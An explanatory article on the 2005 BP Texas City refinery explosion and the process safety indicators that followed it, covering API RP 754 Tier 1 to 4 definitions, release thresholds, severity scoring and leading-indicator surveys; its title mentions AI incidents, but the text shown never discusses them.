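# Process safety indicators after Texas City: how the tiers work, whether they predict major accidents, and what they suggest for AI incidents

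## Texas City and the failure of injury rates as a warning

Process safety means keeping hazardous material and energy inside the equipment that holds them, to prevent fires, explosions and poisonings. Personal safety, also called occupational safety, deals with injuries to individuals from causes such as falls, trips and vehicles. Oil refineries and chemical plants have to manage both, but until the late 2000s the American industry had a standard measure only for personal safety, which was the number of injuries divided by the hours worked. Companies, trade bodies and regulators have since built process safety indicators. Some count releases of hazardous material, while others track the condition of the equipment and procedures that prevent releases.

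An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people, injured 180, and prompted the American work on process safety indicators. The year before, the refinery had recorded the lowest injury rate in its history. The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations but cannot issue fines.

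### How the tower overfilled

The accident began in a unit that made high-octane components for petrol. The unit included the raffinate splitter, a distillation tower 170 feet (52 m) tall that separated a hydrocarbon mixture into lighter and heavier fractions. In normal operation, liquid collects only in the bottom few feet of the tower. Operators were restarting the tower after a month of maintenance. Amoco, which owned the refinery before BP, had calculated in 1996 that incidents were ten times more likely during startup than during normal operation.

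The night shift began pumping liquid into the tower at 2:15 a.m. A high-level alarm sounded at 3:09, but a second, independent alarm, set slightly higher, never went off. The crew stopped when the level gauge read 99 per cent. That reading should have corresponded to about 9 feet of liquid, but the tower held 13 feet. Crews normally filled the tower past the prescribed level because a drop in level could leave the furnace that heated its contents with too little liquid and shut the startup down.

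The day shift resumed filling the tower at 9:51 with the outlet valve closed. The written procedure called for an open outlet, but the crew had received confused instructions about which storage tanks were full, and the control board operator believed he was not supposed to send the heavy product out. A faulty flow reading indicated that some liquid was leaving. The tower filled for about three hours while almost nothing flowed out.

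The gauge made this very hard to see. It used a displacer, a weight hanging in the liquid, which the liquid pushes up harder as the level rises. Once the liquid covers the displacer, the reading depends only on the liquid's density, and hot liquid is less dense. So as the furnace warmed the tower, the indicated level fell while the real one climbed. At 11:16 a.m. the gauge read 93 per cent and the liquid stood at 67 feet. At 1:04 p.m. it read 78 per cent, equivalent to 7.9 feet, and the liquid stood at 158 feet. The operator saw a slightly high level coming down, as he expected during warm-up. The sight glass might have shown him that the reading was wrong, but it had been unreadable for years.

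Shortly before one o'clock he got liquid flowing out of the tower, but for a few minutes this made matters worse because the hot outflow passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed. The contents of the tower heated quickly and swelled, and at about 1:14 they spilled over the top into the vapour pipe. That pipe ran 148 feet down the side of the tower to three relief valves, set to open at 40 to 42 pounds per square inch (psi). The weight of the liquid in the pipe raised the pressure at the valves from about 21 psi to about 64. The valves opened for six minutes and released about 51,900 gallons (196,500 litres) into a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching discharges, with a tall stack open to the air.

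The drum and stack together held 22,800 gallons. Their 1950s design had no flare, which most such outlets use to burn off escaping vapour. Some of the liquid drained to the sewer. The rest filled the stack, and about 7,600 gallons shot out of the top in a geyser, broke into droplets as it fell and evaporated into a flammable cloud. The cloud ignited at 1:20 p.m., most likely from an idling diesel pickup about 25 feet from the drum. None of the 15 people killed had any part in the startup. All were contractors working in or near office trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

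Engineers call an escape like this a loss of primary containment, which is an unplanned or uncontrolled release of material from the tank, pipe or vessel meant to hold it. A barrier is any equipment, procedure or person that stops a hazard from becoming an accident or limits the harm. Texas City had many barriers, but several were not working. Operators had reported the level gauge, the sight glass and a pressure control valve as faulty before the startup, and nobody had repaired them. The day before the explosion, a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the alarms because there was no time, then initialled the checks as complete. The one supervisor who knew the unit left for a family emergency at 10:47 a.m., and no one replaced him.

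### What BP's managers were watching

The safety number that mattered at BP was the recordable injury rate, as defined by the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA:

rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The constant is roughly the number of hours 100 full-time workers work in a year. BP included deaths, which OSHA's version excludes, and counted each death the same as one injury.

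Texas City was doing very well by injury rate. Its rate for 2004 was nearly one-third of the refining average, even though three workers died there that year and a ruptured furnace pipe started a $30 million fire. Six days before the explosion, the head of the site told his supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever". The injury rate was also the only safety measure in the 2003–04 bonus scheme, which gave safety a weight of 10 per cent and cost categories 50 per cent. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP's head of health and safety for refining said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because injury rates had improved.

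Other measures got worse. Losses of containment at the refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The share of process safety action items closed on time fell from 95 to 79 per cent over the same years, and the site's process safety manager linked the fall to a 2003 decision to drop that measure from the bonus formula. Release counts depend on how a release is defined and how diligently staff report. An earlier internal study raised fears of a major incident, citing "over 80" hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001 together, a figure that can hardly use the same definition as 399 in one year. More diligent reporting seems an unlikely explanation for the later rise, because the site's own business plan warned that staff were not reporting everything "in fear of consequences".

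Trevor Kletz, a process safety specialist whom the Board cites, said that "the lost time rate is not a measure of process safety." Injury rates carry little information about the risk of an overfilled tower, partly because most recordable injuries come from common mishaps such as slips and falls. The refinery's 1,800 or so BP employees worked about 3.6 million hours a year, so 18 recordable injuries made a rate of 1.0. An overfill that vents a cloud adds nothing to the rate if the cloud blows away without injuring anyone. Handrails, harnesses and careful habits reduce falls, whereas preventing an overfill depends on gauge calibration, alarm tests and the size of a drum. In 2004 the refinery's behavioural programme logged 48,000 observations of people at work, but these did not typically cover process safety.

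This argument rests on a mechanism and illustrates it with one case, a refinery that was investigated because it had an explosion. Refineries with low injury rates and no explosion do not get comparable federal investigations. Texas City shows that a refinery can have a very good injury rate and a very bad process safety record. Testing whether the two are unrelated in general would require data from many sites.

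### Eight earlier releases

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found eight earlier serious incidents involving the same blowdown system between 1994 and 2004. No single database held them, so the Board pieced them together from logbooks, interviews, environmental reports and fire department records.

| Date | What happened | What the owner did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Feb 1994 | Another tower in the unit overfilled; relief valves sent vapour out of the stack | Safety investigation, jointly with the next incident; two reviews of the blowdown system never signed off |
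| 17 Feb 1994 | Leaking relief valves released vapour | As above |
| 27 Feb 1994 | Relief valves opened five or six times over four hours; large cloud near the ground | Logged as one discharge of two or three minutes; no safety report |
| 8 May 1995 | A vent valve stood open for over 20 hours during a startup of the raffinate section | Environmental inquiry blamed operator error; valve positions marked |
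| 4 Oct 1998 | Stack caught fire in a storm | No investigation, no database entry |
| 16 Jan 1999 | Liquid overflowed from the drum to the sewers and gave off a vapour cloud; the drum's alarm failed | No report |
| 23 Jul 2000 | Stack burned through five 12-hour shifts | No investigation, no database entry |
| 25 Mar 2004 | Power loss; relief valves lifted and a cloud formed | Environmental report only |

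The Board's counts of how many of these the owners investigated range from zero to three, but its case-by-case listing supports two, both from February 1994. How staff classified the releases is perhaps more telling than how many were investigated. When staff recorded a release at all, they mostly recorded it as pollution, in pounds emitted, so someone reading the entries would have had little reason to think about ignition.

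Two further sets of events resembled the 2005 accident even more closely. In 15 of the splitter's 19 previous startups, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge, in eight of them for more than an hour. BP had a computer system for flagging departures from safe operating limits, but nobody had set an upper limit for the level in this tower or switched on the function that reported to managers. In August 2004, relief valves on a neighbouring unit filled that unit's blowdown drum, the drum's high-level alarm failed, and 840 gallons of liquid came out of the stack but did not ignite. BP's investigators blamed operator error and the alarm's faulty switch, and did not question the use of a drum that was too small and open to the air.

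Events like these are precursors, which are smaller events or conditions that can lead to a particular kind of major accident. An engineer can say which further step would have turned each precursor into the disaster, which is not true of every event in a general count of mishaps. For the release of August 2004, that step was a spark. Engineers had recognized this danger before the accident, although hindsight makes it easier to see. OSHA cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe in 1992, then withdrew the citation in a settlement. In 2002, BP's engineers proposed connecting this very system to a flare, but BP chose a cheaper option.

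### The findings of 2007

Two inquiries, one by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board and one by an independent panel, reported within about two months of each other. In August 2005, while its own investigation was still running, the Board issued the first urgent recommendation in its history, calling on BP to convene independent experts to examine its safety culture. BP then set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James A. Baker III. The panel's remit covered all five of BP's American refineries but not the root causes of the explosion.

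The panel concluded that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety performance" (quoted in CBS News, *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*). A summary by the Department of Energy (2007) adds that BP did track some measures relevant to process safety, but did not understand or accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident. Its reporting system also combined figures from individual refineries before they reached executives, so executives often did not receive bad news about a particular site. Better indicators alone would not have fixed either problem, but the panel still asked for an integrated set of leading and lagging process safety indicators in the seventh of its ten recommendations.

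The Board's own report, in March 2007, traced the disaster to failures at every level of the company, including budget cuts, worn-out equipment and a workforce afraid to report problems. It also showed that, before the disaster, BP engineers had warned against relying on injury rates. After three incidents in 2000 at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, three of the company's process safety engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article in 2004. The article said that traditional injury measures were a poor guide to process safety and that companies needed indicators specific to major hazards.

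Most of the Board's recommendations concerned BP, but in one it asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to write a national standard for process safety indicators, some for nationwide public reporting and others for use inside each plant. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) restates the Board's reasoning, which was that the refining and petrochemical industries as a whole had no standardised and demonstrably effective indicators of this kind, and that public reporting was extremely weak or absent. API responded with Recommended Practice 754, first published in 2010, which the Board eventually accepted with a reservation about who had drafted it. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013), BP had also begun reporting losses of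 containment, fires and overdue inspections to its executives every quarter.

### Leading, lagging and the accident pyramid

Both inquiries relied on the distinction between lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator counts failures or harm that have already happened, such as injuries, fires or releases. A leading indicator checks whether the activities and barriers that prevent failures are in place and working, such as the share of alarms tested on schedule or of faulty instruments repaired before a startup. An accurate leading indicator would have looked very bad at Texas City on 22 March 2005, but the paperwork wrongly showed the alarm checks as done.

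Whether an event is lagging or an early warning depends on the outcome being considered. The August 2004 release was a lagging indicator of whether the drum and its alarm worked, but an early warning that the refinery might explode. Using releases as early warnings assumes that small events help predict large ones.

That assumption has long been known as the accident pyramid. Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, proposed in 1931 that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. Later writers changed the ratios but kept the pyramid shape. The pyramid is hard to dispute as a description, because small events nearly always outnumber large ones. Using it for prediction also requires that small and large events share causes, so that reducing the small ones also reduces the large ones, and a count of the small ones can stand in for large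 ones too rare to count.

Texas City fits poorly with a pyramid built from injuries, because minor injuries were falling in the years before the explosion. It fits much better with a pyramid built from releases, because smaller releases had come from the same stack and the yearly total of releases was rising. But this is evidence from a single refinery, chosen after the accident, and whether counts of small releases predict major accidents elsewhere has still to be tested.

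## How API 754 sorts and scores a release

Recommended Practice 754 is based on definitions from an earlier guide by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), according to CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018). CCPS, a branch of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers that helps companies prevent accidents, set up a committee in 2006 to agree on common measures. The committee's guide came out in December 2007. CCPS later revised the guide to match Recommended Practice 754, so that a company could use either document and classify an event the same way.

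Tiers 1 and 2 of API's *Recommended Practice 754* count releases and suit public reporting, while Tiers 3 and 4 are for use inside each plant. API revised the standard in 2016 and 2021. The criteria below come from the 2021 edition, as given in API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022). In August 2026, API published a fourth edition that adjusts the dollar thresholds for inflation (API, 2026), so the dollar amounts below are out of date.

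### Is it a release from a process?

Every Tier 1 or Tier 2 event involves a loss of primary containment from a process. API defines a process broadly, to include reactors, pipes, furnaces, storage tanks, wastewater plants and the warehouses that supply production. The material does not have to be dangerous in itself. Steam, hot water and compressed air all qualify, but API sets no threshold quantity for them, so a release counts as Tier 1 or Tier 2 only if it hurts someone or has another listed consequence. A spill from a storage tank is a loss of primary containment even if the wall around the tank catches all of it, because the material has still left the tank.

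API 754 excludes many events, including office fires, laboratory spills, routine emissions under a permit, releases from trucks or ships that are not connected to the plant, and ordinary workplace accidents. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) gives the example of a worker who falls from a ladder in a process unit and loses a day's work. Happening in a process unit doesn't make the fall a process safety event, but it would be one if a chemical release caused it.

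The company that operates the unit records the event, including any harm to contractors. Under this rule, BP's record would have included all 15 deaths at Texas City.

### What the release did

A release counts as Tier 1 or Tier 2 if it meets any one of several criteria for that tier. If it qualifies for both, it counts only as Tier 1.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to an employee or contractor | Death, or an injury that leaves the person unfit for work on any later day | Recordable injury, such as one that needs more than first aid |
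| Harm to anyone else | Death or hospital admission | No criterion |
| Official order to the community | Evacuation or shelter-in-place, even as a precaution | No criterion |
| Fire or explosion | Direct cost of $100,000 or more | Direct cost of $2,500 or more |
| Unignited release | Tier 1 threshold quantity or more in any one hour | Tier 2 threshold quantity or more in any one hour |
| Discharge through a relief device, or emission beyond what a permit allows | Tier 1 threshold quantity or more in any one hour, plus one of four further consequences | Tier 2 threshold quantity or more in any one hour, plus one of the same four consequences |

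Direct cost covers repairs, clean-up and waste disposal. It leaves out lost production, fines and the cost of fighting the fire. A fire that shuts a unit for a month but costs $90,000 to repair is therefore a Tier 2 event, as long as nobody is badly hurt. Some companies do not estimate the cost of small fires and instead assume that any damage needing repair exceeds $2,500.

Because the injury criteria apply to any material, some Tier 1 events have little to do with major accidents. A steam leak that scalds a worker and keeps them off work the next day is a Tier 1 event, and so is an explosion that levels a unit.

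### How much escaped in an hour

If a release harmed nobody and did not catch fire, its tier depends on the threshold quantity for the material. API groups materials by hazard. For the first edition, its committee chose the United Nations classes for transporting dangerous goods. API's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2010) explains that this was the only system the committee considered that ranked toxic chemicals by how readily they evaporate as well as by how poisonous they are. A poison that evaporates can drift, so it endangers more people than one that stays liquid. Since 2021, companies have been allowed to use the classes from chemical safety labels instead, as long as they keep to one system.

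The table gives six of the standard's groups, in kilograms released within any one hour.

| Material | Tier 1 outdoors | Tier 1 indoors | Tier 2 outdoors | Tier 2 indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most toxic gases and vapours | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Least toxic class of inhalation hazard | 200 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Flammable gases | 500 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Highly flammable liquids, most crude oil | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
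| Nitrogen and similar suffocating gases | 2,000 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Strong acids and alkalis | None | None | 1,000 | 500 |

Outdoors, the Tier 2 threshold is a tenth of the Tier 1 threshold wherever both exist. Indoors, the Tier 1 threshold drops to a tenth of its outdoor value, because a building traps the material and makes escape harder. API counts any structure with four walls, a floor and a roof as indoors, even with the doors open and the fans running. The Tier 2 threshold only halves indoors, so the Tier 2 range there is narrow. An indoor leak of flammable gas is in Tier 2 from 25 kg and in Tier 1 from 50 kg.

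The one-hour limit is meant to pick out sudden releases. If a tank loses 2,400 kg of flammable gas at a steady 100 kg an hour, the release is a Tier 2 event because it never reaches the outdoor Tier 1 threshold of 500 kg in any one hour. If the same amount escaped in 20 minutes, it would be a Tier 1 event. When nobody knows how long a release lasted, for instance because a drain valve was open overnight, CCPS advises companies to assume that everything came out within one hour, which puts the event in the highest tier that its total quantity allows.

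### Relief valves and flares

A relief valve that opens to stop a vessel from bursting is doing its job, but it also lets material out. API treats the discharge as a loss of primary containment, because nobody planned it. It then applies a stricter test than for a leak, on the assumption that engineers designed the outlet to disperse or destroy the material safely. The discharge counts only if the quantity passes the threshold and one of four things also happens:

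- liquid falls to the ground along with the vapour, which engineers call rainout;
- the discharge reaches a potentially unsafe location, for example by forming a flammable mixture at ground level;
- people on the site have to shelter or evacuate, other than as a precaution;
- the authorities take measures to protect the public, such as closing a road.

Sites measure the quantity at the relief valve but judge the consequence where the material reaches the open air. A refinery can therefore send many tonnes of gas through its relief valves to a flare without a Tier 1 or Tier 2 event, as long as the flare burns the gas cleanly. A site must count a discharge to an unsafe location whether or not anyone was there, which removes one element of luck from the count. The same four conditions apply when a furnace stack or similar source emits more than its permit allows.

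### From events to a rate

Large sites tend to have more events than small ones, so API converts the counts into an event rate, with the same formula as the injury rate:

event rate = number of events × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A site calculates this rate separately for Tier 1 and Tier 2. Hours worked include contractors' hours but exclude major construction projects, because a big project could add enough hours to make the rate look low. Companies may use 1,000,000 in place of 200,000 if they already do so for injuries. At 3.6 million hours a year, roughly what BP's own employees worked at Texas City, one Tier 1 event gives a rate of 0.056 per 200,000 hours.

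Hours worked are an odd denominator because the danger in a refinery comes mainly from what is in its vessels. If a plant automates and halves its workforce, its event rate will double even if the number of releases stays the same. API considered alternatives, including the quantity of material processed and the Dow Fire and Explosion Index, a score for the fire hazard of a unit. It chose hours because companies already collect them, they have some bearing on harm, and they work for many kinds of plant.

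The drafting committee reconsidered the choice of denominator for the 2016 edition. Its vice-chair, Kelly Keim of ExxonMobil, reported in a 2017 trade magazine article, Chemical Processing's *Process Safety*, that hours worked had given substantially the same results as any other proposed denominator. The article gives no supporting figures. Even if this is true across the industry, it may not be true for a single site whose staffing changes sharply.

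### Severity points

The event rate counts all Tier 1 events equally, although the tier has no upper limit on severity. API therefore gives each Tier 1 event a severity weight, the sum of its points in five categories. Tier 2 events receive no points.

| Points | People | Direct cost of fire or explosion | Quantity released, as a multiple of the Tier 1 threshold | Community | Environment off the site |
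|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recordable injury to a worker | $100,000 to $1 million | 1 to 3 | Shelter-in-place, road closure or evacuation under 3 hours | Clean-up of $100,000 to $1 million |
| 3 | Worker unfit for work on a later day; outsider needs more than first aid | $1 million to $10 million | 3 to 9 | Shelter-in-place or road closure over 3 hours; evacuation of 3 to 24 hours | Clean-up of $1 million to $10 million; small-scale harm to wildlife |
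| 9 | One worker dies; one outsider admitted to hospital | $10 million to $100 million | 9 to 27 | Evacuation of 24 to 48 hours | Clean-up of $10 million to $100 million; medium-scale harm to wildlife |
| 27 | Several workers die; several outsiders admitted to hospital; one outsider dies | $100 million or more | 27 or more | Evacuation over 48 hours | Clean-up of $100 million or more; large-scale harm to wildlife |

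Two notes to the table substantially affect the scores. Material that stays inside secondary containment, such as the wall around a tank, earns no points for quantity. The quantity released also does not count when there is a fire or explosion, because the other categories then measure the damage.

CCPS gives the range of possible scores as 1 to 135, where 135 is 27 points in each of the five categories. The notes seem to imply a range of 0 to 108 instead. An event that scores for fire damage cannot also score for quantity, so at most four categories can count. A large spill of heavy oil that stays entirely inside its containment wall is a Tier 1 event but appears to score nothing.

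API does not intend the scores to rank Tier 1 events from least to most serious, and it does not claim that equal points in different categories mean equal harm. This is sensible for single events, but CCPS also defines a severity rate, which adds up the points of all Tier 1 events and divides by hours worked. Anyone who uses that rate has to treat a point for fire damage as equal to a point for injury.

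The points also reflect value judgements within a single category, since the death of one member of the public scores 27 and the death of one worker scores 9. Each step up the table triples the points, but a step takes three times the quantity of material released or ten times the damage cost. Points therefore rise in proportion to the quantity released, but only about as fast as the square root of the cost. Twenty-seven fires costing $100,000 each score as many damage points in total as one fire costing $100 million, although their combined cost is only $2.7 million.

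### One gas leak, four outcomes

Suppose an outdoor pipe leaks flammable gas at 1,600 kg an hour. The table shows how the rules apply to the leak, assuming no harm or damage beyond what the table lists.

| Quantity released | What happens | Tier | Severity weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 kg in one hour | The gas blows away | Tier 1 | 3, because the quantity is 3.2 times the threshold |
| 400 kg | The gas blows away | Tier 2 | None |
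| 40 kg | The gas blows away | Neither | None |
| 40 kg | The gas ignites, and a worker with burns misses the next day | Tier 1 | 3, for the injury |

The three leaks that blow away differ in how soon somebody stops them. At this rate, 400 kg escapes in 15 minutes and 40 kg in a minute and a half. A site with good gas detectors and quick-closing valves will stop would-be Tier 1 leaks while they are still smaller, and it deserves its lower Tier 1 count.

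The two 40 kg leaks have the same hole, gas and response time, but one is in no tier and the other is in Tier 1 because a spark ignited the gas while a worker was close enough to be burned. Sites can control ignition sources and keep people away, but on any given day much of the outcome depends on luck. The burn also gives the small leak 3 points, as many as a leak 40 times larger that harmed nobody.

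Luck has less effect on how large releases are classified. The 1,600 kg leak is in Tier 1 although it did no harm, because the threshold quantity is a proxy for the harm it could have done. Using a quantity threshold is probably the best feature of the design, and it would have made a difference at Texas City, where large releases that did not ignite mostly went uninvestigated. Companies must also record which criteria each event met, so an analyst can separate events that qualified by quantity from those that qualified only because someone was hurt.

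Ignition can also move an event to a less severe tier, because API's quantity criterion applies to unignited releases. Read literally, the criterion puts a 1,600 kg leak that catches fire, hurts nobody and does $50,000 of damage in Tier 2, even though the same leak would be in Tier 1 if it dispersed without igniting. CCPS lists one quantity criterion with the word "unignited" and another without it, so companies could reasonably disagree about such a case. The fourth edition refines the guidance on assessing fires, explosions and unignited releases.

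### Scoring Texas City

The explosion of March 2005 came five years before API 754, but the Chemical Safety Board's findings are enough to classify it under the 2021 rules. The explosion met the Tier 1 criteria for both deaths and relief-valve discharges, but it would still have counted as one Tier 1 event.

The deaths score 27 points, the same as two deaths would have. The quantity released scores none because there was an explosion. Points for damage depend on the direct cost, which excludes lost production and fines and so is smaller than the company's total loss. An explosion of this size very likely did at least $10 million of damage, which would add 9 points, for a total of 36. If damage, community impact and environmental impact each received the top score, the total would be 108.

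If the diesel pickup had not been there and the cloud had blown away, the release could still have scored 27 points, the same as the 15 deaths. The relief valves passed about 51,900 gallons, or 1,236 barrels, which is 177 times API's 7-barrel threshold for highly flammable liquids, if the tower's contents belonged in that group. If the site counted only the 7,600 gallons that shot out of the stack, the multiple would be 26, just short of the top band, and the score would be 9. API uses the quantity at the relief valve to decide the tier, but its severity table counts what escapes secondary containment, and the two can differ widely for a system like this one.

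More recent accidents show why API warns against ranking events by their scores. At the Deer Park refinery in Texas in October 2024, workers opened the wrong section of pipe, and more than 27,000 pounds (12,200 kg) of hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas, escaped in just under an hour. Two contractors died, according to Chemical Processing's *CSB Issues New Incident Reports, Final Findings on PEMEX, Dow Chemical Releases*. Their deaths score 27 points. The amount released was 61 times the threshold for even the least toxic class of inhalation hazard, which adds another 27. Deer Park therefore scores at least 54 points, twice what Texas City scores for its 15 deaths. The same article reports an estimated $924 million of damage from a 2025 fire at a refinery in Martinez, California. That damage scores 27 points, the same as $100 million of damage would.

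The August 2004 release from a neighbouring stack at Texas City would also have counted under the rules. The stack released 840 gallons (20 barrels), nearly three times the threshold for highly flammable liquids, even without counting the liquid that stayed in the drum. If it escaped within an hour, the release was a Tier 1 event, because the liquid came through relief valves and fell to the ground. BP would then have had a Tier 1 event from the same kind of blowdown drum seven months before the disaster, though its managers might not have acted on it.

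### What the revisions changed

The 2016 edition moved some events up a tier and others down. According to Chemical Processing, the committee raised the Tier 1 threshold for fire damage from $25,000 to $100,000, to bring fires more into line with the other Tier 1 criteria. It left the Tier 2 threshold at $2,500, so some fires moved from Tier 1 to Tier 2 and the combined total stayed the same. It also cut the indoor Tier 1 thresholds from half the outdoor quantity to a tenth, after computer models of how gases spread showed that much smaller indoor releases could do similar harm, even in well-ventilated buildings. Finally, it added nitrogen and similar gases to the materials covered, because they can suffocate people when released in large quantities.

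The largest change in 2021 concerned corrosive materials. The committees at API and CCPS concluded that releases of acids and alkalis tended to do less damage than releases of toxic or flammable materials. They moved strong acids and alkalis from Tier 1 to the lowest group in Tier 2 and removed moderate ones from the thresholds. CCPS notes that companies may therefore report fewer events even though the quantity of corrosives released has not fallen. Clearer definitions of terms such as direct cost and indoor release may also have lowered the counts.

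The next table applies the three editions to the same events, assuming no injuries or evacuations.

| Event | 2010 edition | 2016 edition | 2021 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire with $60,000 of direct cost | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| 100 kg of flammable gas released indoors | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| 3,000 kg of nitrogen released outdoors | Neither | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| 5,000 kg of strong acid released outdoors | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
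| 5,000 kg of moderate acid released outdoors | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Neither |

A plant that had the same releases every year could therefore show a different Tier 1 rate under each edition. The size and direction of the change would depend on what the plant handles. One that uses a lot of sulphuric acid would seem to improve in 2021, and one with many indoor gas lines would seem to get worse in 2016. Between editions, inflation also raises the cost of the same repair, so more fires reach the fixed dollar threshold for each tier.

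The proper remedy is to sort the old events again under the new rules. A site with good records can do this, but it is harder with industry data because of what API collects. For each event, API requires the material's hazard group and whether the release was indoors, but not the number of kilograms released or the exact cost of a fire. An analyst could remove strong acids from the earlier years, but could not tell a $60,000 fire from a $600,000 one unless the event description gave the cost.

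Severity weights have a shorter history than the counts. The first edition offered a severity rate as an option. The committee considered making severity weights compulsory in the 2016 edition, but the proposal failed, so collecting them stayed optional. The 2021 edition required them of any company that claims to follow the standard. Companies that reported severity before then did so by choice and may not have been typical.

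### Releases below the thresholds

A site can leak a lot of material without recording a Tier 1 or Tier 2 event. Flammable gas escaping outdoors at 40 kg an hour never reaches the Tier 2 threshold of 50 kg in an hour. Over a week, the leak releases 6,720 kg, more than 13 times the one-hour threshold for Tier 1. Ten separate leaks of 40 kg in ten days also fall outside both tiers because API does not add them together, although they might well point to a failing maintenance programme.

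There are good reasons to leave small leaks out when comparing companies. Slow leaks in the open air seldom build up a cloud big enough to explode, and API designed the thresholds around sudden harm. Large releases are also harder to miss or hide. Counting every leak would worsen the reporting problem seen at Texas City, because a plant that bought better detectors would record more leaks. A threshold makes the count less sensitive to this but doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to estimate how much escaped, and if the threshold is 500 kg, the plant has an incentive to estimate 480 kg rather than 510.

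The objection is stronger when the aim is to warn a particular site. Small leaks happen far more often than large ones, so they could show a change sooner, but the public counts exclude them. At Texas City, the repeated overfilling of the tower during earlier startups was an even more useful warning, and it involved no release. As long as the liquid stayed inside the tower, those startups would not have counted in Tier 1 or Tier 2, however low API had set the thresholds. API leaves such events to Tier 3, and companies keep Tier 3 results internal.

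## Leading indicators: API Tiers 3 and 4 and the British paired method

When a release counts in Tier 1 or Tier 2, the barriers that should have prevented it have already failed. API 754's two lower tiers cover earlier signs of trouble. Tier 3 indicators count challenges to safety systems that stopped short of a Tier 2 event, and Tier 4 indicators measure how well people carry out the routine work that maintains the barriers.

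The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published a different method in 2006, four years before API's standard. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators*, usually known by its series number, HSG254, starts from the accidents that could happen at one site and gives each set of safeguards its own leading and lagging indicators.

### Tier 3: challenges to safety systems

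CCPS gives four main kinds of Tier 3 event:

- the process goes beyond its safe operating limits, for instance for pressure or liquid level;
- a safety system has to act, as when a relief valve opens or an automatic shutdown trips;
- an inspection or test finds a vessel, tank or pipe outside acceptable limits;
- material escapes, but too little of it for Tier 2.

Each kind needs its own counting rule. Corrosion thins the walls of vessels and pipes, so inspectors measure them at many points and compare the readings with the required thickness. If a vessel has been running at a pressure too high for its thinned wall, CCPS counts one event, however many readings fell short. It also counts one event for a pipe circuit if the thin spots are on the same line, in the same material and in the same service. A tank with 30 thin spots therefore counts as one event, and three lines with one thin spot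 each count as three. The rule keeps extra readings from inflating the count, but a badly corroded tank counts the same as one with a single thin spot.

CCPS counts every valid signal to a shutdown system as a demand, whether or not the device responds. A compressor that stops as designed and one that fails to stop each add one to the total. The second is much more alarming, so a site also needs to record failures separately. If a shutdown system receives 20 valid signals in a year and fails to respond to one, its 5 per cent failure rate is a better guide to its condition than the total of 20 demands.

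Excursions beyond operating limits are harder to count consistently, because a plant has more than one set of limits. CCPS's examples include pressures, temperatures and flows that leave the normal operating window but stay within the safe limits, and more serious departures that force an emergency shutdown. A site that counts the milder kind will record far more events than an identical site that does not. Excursions also can't be counted where no limit has been set. At Texas City, nobody had set an upper limit for the tower's level, so the count might well have been zero even though the tower was repeatedly overfilled.

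CCPS sets no acceptable number of Tier 3 events and treats a large or rising number as a warning. A rise can also reflect better reporting, because near-miss reports tend to increase when a site first asks for them and staff start to notice more. A manager can partly distinguish better reporting from worsening safety by looking at events that the control system logs automatically, such as shutdown trips, which depend less on staff's willingness to report. CCPS also recommends comparing the tiers. A site that records three Tier 1 events and four Tier 3 events in a year is probably failing to capture most of its near misses.

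### Tier 4: routine safety work

Tier 4 covers the work that keeps barriers in order. In testimony to the Chemical Safety Board, API (2012) gave examples such as closing action items, completing training on schedule, inspecting safety-critical equipment and holding emergency drills. Many of the action items come from hazard studies, in which a team works through what could go wrong in a process and lists what needs fixing. Tier 4 also commonly covers the control of changes, which means reviewing the risks of a new pump, procedure or staffing plan before introducing it.

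A typical Tier 4 indicator is the share of inspections that staff complete on time:

share on time = inspections of safety-critical equipment completed by their due date ÷ inspections due in the period × 100

If 200 inspections fall due in a quarter and staff complete 188 on time, the result is 94 per cent. The company has to decide which equipment is safety-critical, whether an inspection that a manager agreed to postpone counts as late, and how low the percentage can fall before someone must act.

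API requires companies that follow the standard to use indicators in both tiers but lets them choose which. CCPS's *Process Safety Leading Indicators Industry Survey*, published in 2013, shows what they chose. Of the 43 companies that responded, 41 used leading indicators, and the number per company ranged from 3 to 28. CCPS counted Tier 3 measures as leading indicators. The table lists some of the indicators the companies used.

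| Indicator | Companies using it |
|---|---|
| Audit actions that are overdue or have an approved extension | 34 |
| Hazard-study actions that are overdue or have an approved extension | 33 |
| Inspections of safety-critical equipment completed on time | 31 |
| Demands on safety systems | 27 |
| Training for critical positions | 26 |
| Excursions beyond safe operating limits | 21 |
| Containment inspections or tests with results outside limits | 18 |
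| Audited changes that met every part of the site's procedure | 17 |
| Time the plant ran with safety-critical equipment in a failed state | 7 |
| Startups after a change in which the change caused no safety problem | 5 |

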